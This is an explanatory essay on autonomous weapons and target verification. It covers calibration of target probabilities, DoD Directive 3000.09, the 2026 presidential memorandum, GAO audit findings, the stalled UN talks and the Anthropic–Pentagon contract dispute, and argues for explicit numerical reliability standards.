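Neither the treaty nor the courts have set the required certainty as a percentage. In 2003 the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, ruling on the shelling and sniping of Sarajevo, asked whether it was reasonable to believe, on the information available, that the person targeted was a combatant. American policy for some drone strikes has required "near certainty" that no civilian will be hurt, but the government has not published a percentage for that standard.

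A number would at least make the accepted risk visible. If a staff approves strikes on 200 buildings that each have a 0.90 probability of being military, and those probabilities are accurate, it should expect to hit about 20 civilian buildings. Many people who would accept "90% sure" for one target might hesitate to approve a list that probably includes about 20 civilian buildings.

The probability that a target is military is not enough to show that an attack is lawful, because the duty to verify also depends on what else the attacker could find out. Suppose two buildings each have a 0.95 probability of being military. For one, there is nothing more to check. For the other, a ten-minute search of public maps and websites could settle the question. The attacker must do that search if there is time, even if 0.95 would otherwise be enough.

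The search can expose civilian buildings with little staff time. Among 100 such buildings, about five are civilian. Searching all 100 takes less than 17 hours of staff time, and if it exposes three of the five, the probability that each of the remaining 97 is not civilian rises to about 0.98.

The law also limits how far a commander can lower the firing threshold by weighing the harms of different errors. In an earlier example, a ship under attack could fire at a contact with only a 0.17 probability of being a missile. The presumption of civilian status does not rule this out if the only other possibility is a friendly jet. But if the contact could well be an airliner, the crew would be firing at something that is probably not a missile and may be full of civilians. That would be very hard to defend as a reasonable precaution, however the commander had weighed the harms.

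### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on weapons with autonomous functions is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers friendly fire as well as civilian harm, because it defines an "unintended engagement" as the use of force against people or objects that commanders did not intend to target.

The directive classifies a weapon by whether the weapon or an operator selects its targets. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, individually or as a specific group. A drone sent to attack a particular formation of enemy tanks is semi-autonomous, but one sent to find and attack any tank of a certain model is autonomous, because a model does not count as a specific group. A system with both modes, like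 Patriot, counts as autonomous.

The design of both kinds must leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" about when to use force. This does not require a person to approve every shot. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the U.S. government called "appropriate" a flexible term and said the right level could differ between weapons, and even between functions of one weapon. A commander can exercise judgment by deciding when and where to switch a system on and what to use it against.

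Tests must be realistic and include an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures, so a test without decoys or jamming would be hard to justify. Before the military fields an autonomous weapon that needs senior approval, officials must also confirm that someone will monitor changes in its surroundings and input data. The weapon needs a new review if its algorithm, target set or operating environment changes substantially from what they approved. For a learned classifier, moving from desert to snow could be such a change.

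Some of the directive's other requirements address failures from earlier cases. The controls must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system does. In 2003, the officer who ordered the Patriot launchers to "ready" did not realize that the system would then fire on its own. The display must also give clear feedback on the system's status, which the crew of the Gettysburg lacked when their IFF equipment failed.

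### Stop or ask

A weapon must complete its attack within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operators intended. If it cannot, it must end the attack or get more input from an operator before continuing. An operator's silence therefore cannot authorize the weapon to continue, unlike in Patriot's automatic mode. If a system reaches one of its limits and prompts an operator for input, it also may not switch to a lower firing threshold when nobody responds.

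This clause is weak because it depends on the system detecting that it has reached a limit. A drone can measure its position and flight time, but it can't measure whether the truck below is a missile launcher. If the classifier wrongly labels the truck a launcher with a score of 0.99, the drone receives no signal to stop.

Commanders can partly close this gap, because the directive lets them set "other relevant environmental and operational constraints". They could require a minimum probability, corrected for the base rate, or a working IFF system. They could also make the system stop or prompt the operator whenever a detector flags an input as unlike the training data. An object that the classifier mislabels with high confidence and the detector accepts would still get through.

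### Exemptions and waivers

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use. The main exemption is for supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles with people aboard against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target equipment and not people. Aegis on a cruiser and a Patriot battery guarding an air base would both fit this description.

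The exemption from senior review is reasonable because such systems are well established and may have only seconds to react. But most of the friendly-fire cases in the public record involve air defense, where software can mistake an aircraft with people aboard for a missile, even though the weapon is meant to target equipment. Exempt systems must still meet the requirements for testing, training and human judgment, but no one outside the program asks about such mistakes in a senior review.

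The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review a weapon would normally require if there is an urgent military need. Section 1061 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* requires notice of these waivers.

Outsiders can't easily tell how strictly officials apply these rules. In 2023, the Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* presented the directive as part of the department's commitment to being a "transparent global leader" on the subject. But DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department has said little about how it has applied the policy to specific weapons.

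### The update due in September 2026

On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by September 3. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which contains the order, also requires an annual review of the directive. As of early December, no updated version appears to be public, so the 2023 text is still the best guide to American policy. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or updated the directive without releasing the new text.

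The memorandum orders agencies to speed up the adoption of AI and remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but it also requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines each term. Robustness means maintaining performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". This is an ambitious standard for image classifiers, whose accuracy often falls sharply in unfamiliar conditions. The memorandum doesn't specify how large a drop is acceptable.

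The memorandum also set a deadline of 120 days, or October 3, for standard methods of testing national-security AI. Agencies were to submit the methods for review at "appropriate classification levels" and publish them only where appropriate, so they may exist without being public.

A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the new directive would prevent friendly fire involving autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons or "targeting recommendations" from decision-support software. Gallego warned that weaker safeguards and rushed testing could endanger American troops and their allies. He added that an enemy might manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into causing an incident, to get the host country to restrict American bases or flights.

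The 2023 directive does not apply to systems that are not weapons, so it may not cover software such as Maven, which helps staff choose targets but does not launch anything. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the update to the directive should treat targeting software as a weapon in its own right, because the software increasingly makes the decisions that matter. It proposes to include any "agent" that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether the agent is inside a drone or commands one.

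That change would cover software that directs a swarm of drones. It might leave out a program that recommends 1,000 targets to people who approve each one in 20 seconds, because a person formally intervenes every time. If the Pentagon wants to prevent errors on strike lists, it will need testing requirements for recommendation software too.

CSIS wants American forces to start experimenting with autonomy now, in their own training areas, because Russia is learning from the autonomous systems it has fielded in Ukraine. The change CSIS proposes is not meant to slow the technology down. CSIS also calls for systematic evaluation of where such systems fail as the military gradually gives them more autonomy.

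### Congress and the Pentagon's own guidelines

A Senate panel approved its own rules on AI and autonomous weapons for the fiscal 2027 defense authorization act, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (July 2026). Both chambers must pass the same text and the president must sign it before the rules become law. By early December there was no clear public indication that this had happened, so a reviewer should not yet treat them as binding.

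The Pentagon's guidelines for responsible AI also have limited force. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on ten Pentagon AI projects, including some that identify targets automatically. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) summarizes the findings. Officials from four projects told the auditors that their requirements were not aligned with the guidelines. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor their systems continuously after deployment.

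These guidelines come from a 2021 memo and are not binding. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and the ten are a small sample of the more than 300 that the Pentagon is building. The answers about monitoring are still worrying, because monitoring is how a unit would find out that a classifier has stopped working well. The office that helps teach the guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorized positions by February.

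In a January speech at SpaceX, Secretary Hegseth argued that the Pentagon should accept some of this risk, saying that the dangers "of moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". That argument would be easier to judge for recognition software if the Pentagon published how often the software is wrong.

### British and NATO rules

Britain is bound by Additional Protocol I, which requires it to verify targets and to review the legality of new weapons. In a 2022 policy, the Ministry of Defence said that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. It promised "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Like the American phrase about appropriate judgment, this wording lets the amount of human involvement vary with the circumstances.

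NATO adopted six principles for military AI in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility, explainability, reliability, governability and the reduction of bias. Under the reliability principle, AI should have well-defined uses, and members should test it for those uses throughout its life. The principles guide members but do not replace their national laws and rules of engagement.

These differences matter when allies fight together. A British officer who receives a target from an American list still has to satisfy Britain's treaty obligations. If the list includes only a label and a score, the officer may not be able to tell what anyone did to verify the target. An ally's rules can also affect the risk of friendly fire as much as one's own. The Tornado's crew died in 2003 because American rules allowed an American battery to fire on a mistaken classification.

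### The UN talks of November 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. The talks were supposed to produce the elements of a possible agreement by 2026. In 2023, the UN secretary-general and the president of the Red Cross jointly asked states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026.

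States discussed autonomous weapons again in Geneva in the late summer or early fall (Fruet, 2026, *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament*). The convention's review conference, held from November 16 to 20, considered what could form the basis of a future instrument (Travers, 2026, *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’*). By the middle of that week, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

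The UN arms conference in Geneva ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. Ziegler (2026) writes in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that the convention's 128 parties reached only a minimal consensus. The headline of JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition. The convention works by consensus, so a few states can block a proposal that most others support.

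Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as states did to ban antipersonnel mines and cluster munitions. Such a treaty would bind only the states that joined it, and the United States and Russia joined neither of the earlier two. For now, the failure in Geneva leaves existing law in place, including the duty to verify targets.

### What the different sides want

In a 2021 position, the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those that use force directly against people. It would allow others only where civilians are absent, with limits on their targets, area, duration and scale, and with people able to supervise them and intervene in time. Automatic missile defense on a warship in the open sea could meet these conditions. An autonomous drone that targets individual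 fighters in a town would fall under the prohibition on using force directly against people.

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, also wants to prohibit weapons that target people. It argues that a machine that reduces a person to data and then kills them violates that person's dignity, however accurate the machine is. Better calibration would not answer this moral objection, but it would be relevant to the Red Cross's concern about unpredictable effects. Even then, a system that is well calibrated on average can still make individual mistakes that remain unexplained.

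Governments that oppose new prohibitions argue that existing law covers autonomous weapons. At earlier UN talks, the United States argued that autonomy can make attacks more accurate and reduce civilian casualties, so a ban could lead to more deaths. It prefers the term "human judgment" to "human control" because a person may use a weapon responsibly without controlling it at every moment. US policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that a growing number of states and organizations want regulation or a ban on ethical grounds.

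Some soldiers think the type of combat should determine whether a person must make the decision to fire. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes leading an Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was closing in. Ramos authorized fire on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks AI that flagged contradictions might have helped. But in close ground combat, Ramos thinks a person should still make the decision, because reading intentions and context takes judgment.

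Air defense incidents give reason to doubt Ramos's concession that autonomous weapons may work in less cluttered places, such as the open ocean or "structured airspace", where telling objects apart is supposedly straightforward. Patriot software mistook jets for missiles over Kuwait and Iraq, and the Gettysburg's crew did the same over the Red Sea. The sky has fewer objects than a city street, but radar provides much less information about each one than a soldier can see.

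### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026 Anthropic, whose language model Claude is part of Maven, refused the Pentagon's demand to drop contract terms that barred the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and in mass surveillance of Americans. The company acknowledged that such weapons might one day be important for defense but argued that the best current models were not reliable enough for them. The Pentagon insisted on the right to use the models for any lawful purpose and objected to a private company setting limits on military operations.

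The dispute ended up in court. The June memorandum then required agencies to ensure that no company can, without government approval, block, disable or change an AI system the military depends on. It also required them, to the extent the law allows, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, report that many see this clause as a response to the dispute with Anthropic.

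*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues that the directive's definitions need an update because people disagree about what an autonomous weapon is. The 2023 directive does not define "fully autonomous". By its definition, a Patriot battery in automatic mode is an autonomous weapon even with a crew ready to stop it, whereas Anthropic was referring to weapons that remove people from the decision entirely.

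Anthropic argued mainly that the models were not reliable enough, a claim that tests could confirm or refute for a given use. One could accept that claim and still agree with the Pentagon, whose argument was about authority, that elected officials and commanders should set the limits.

### The missing numbers

None of the main texts gives a calibration standard, a maximum error rate for identification or a minimum time for human review:

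| Text | Requirement | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I | Do everything feasible to verify the target, and presume civilian status in case of doubt | How much doubt is too much, and how long to keep checking |
| Directive 3000.09 | Realistic tests that give "sufficient confidence", and appropriate human judgment | The acceptable error rate, the accuracy of confidence scores and the time a person needs |
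| NSPM-11 | Reliable, robust, steerable and controllable AI | How reliable, and under which conditions |
| NATO principles | Well-defined uses, with testing throughout the system's life | What result counts as passing |

The directive allows for numerical standards. It makes a senior Pentagon official responsible for overseeing work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability". It also defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission, so someone has to decide what is acceptable. Rules of engagement and test plans are often secret, and some may contain such standards.

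The directive also refers designers to Military Standard 882E, which ranks hazards by severity and likelihood. An appendix gives example probability levels, in which "improbable" means less than one in a million over the life of an item. This lifetime probability would be hard to convert into an error rate per identification. Testers would need about 3 million independent trials without an error just to show that a classifier mislabels fewer than one friendly aircraft in a million.

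Fixed numerical limits would let a reviewer reject a system before anyone dies. Without them, officials can interpret "sufficient confidence" to fit whatever the test showed, especially if a program is late and the military wants the weapon. Civil aviation regulators already use explicit figures. Under American guidance for airliner design, a catastrophic failure is acceptable only if it is expected less than about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can estimate such a rate from the known failure rates of a plane's parts, but it is much harder to estimate one for a learned classifier that an enemy is trying to fool.

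A single numerical limit for all weapons would probably do harm. A ten-minute minimum review would be reasonable before a strike on a building, but would make it impossible to stop a rocket that arrives in 90 seconds. A maximum calibration error could reward developers for testing on easy images or letting the system decline to classify difficult ones. If the figure became public, an enemy could also learn how much deception would keep a system from firing. Some lawyers would add that a permitted error rate could become an excuse to skip further feasible checks once a target has passed.

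These objections are weaker if each program sets its own numbers for a particular weapon, target and place. The numbers could be kept from the enemy but shared with testers, commanders and congressional committees. Staff would have to treat them as a minimum, so that meeting them never replaced the legal duty to make another feasible check. Officials would also have to write down what they consider acceptable before the first shot, which the current texts do not require.
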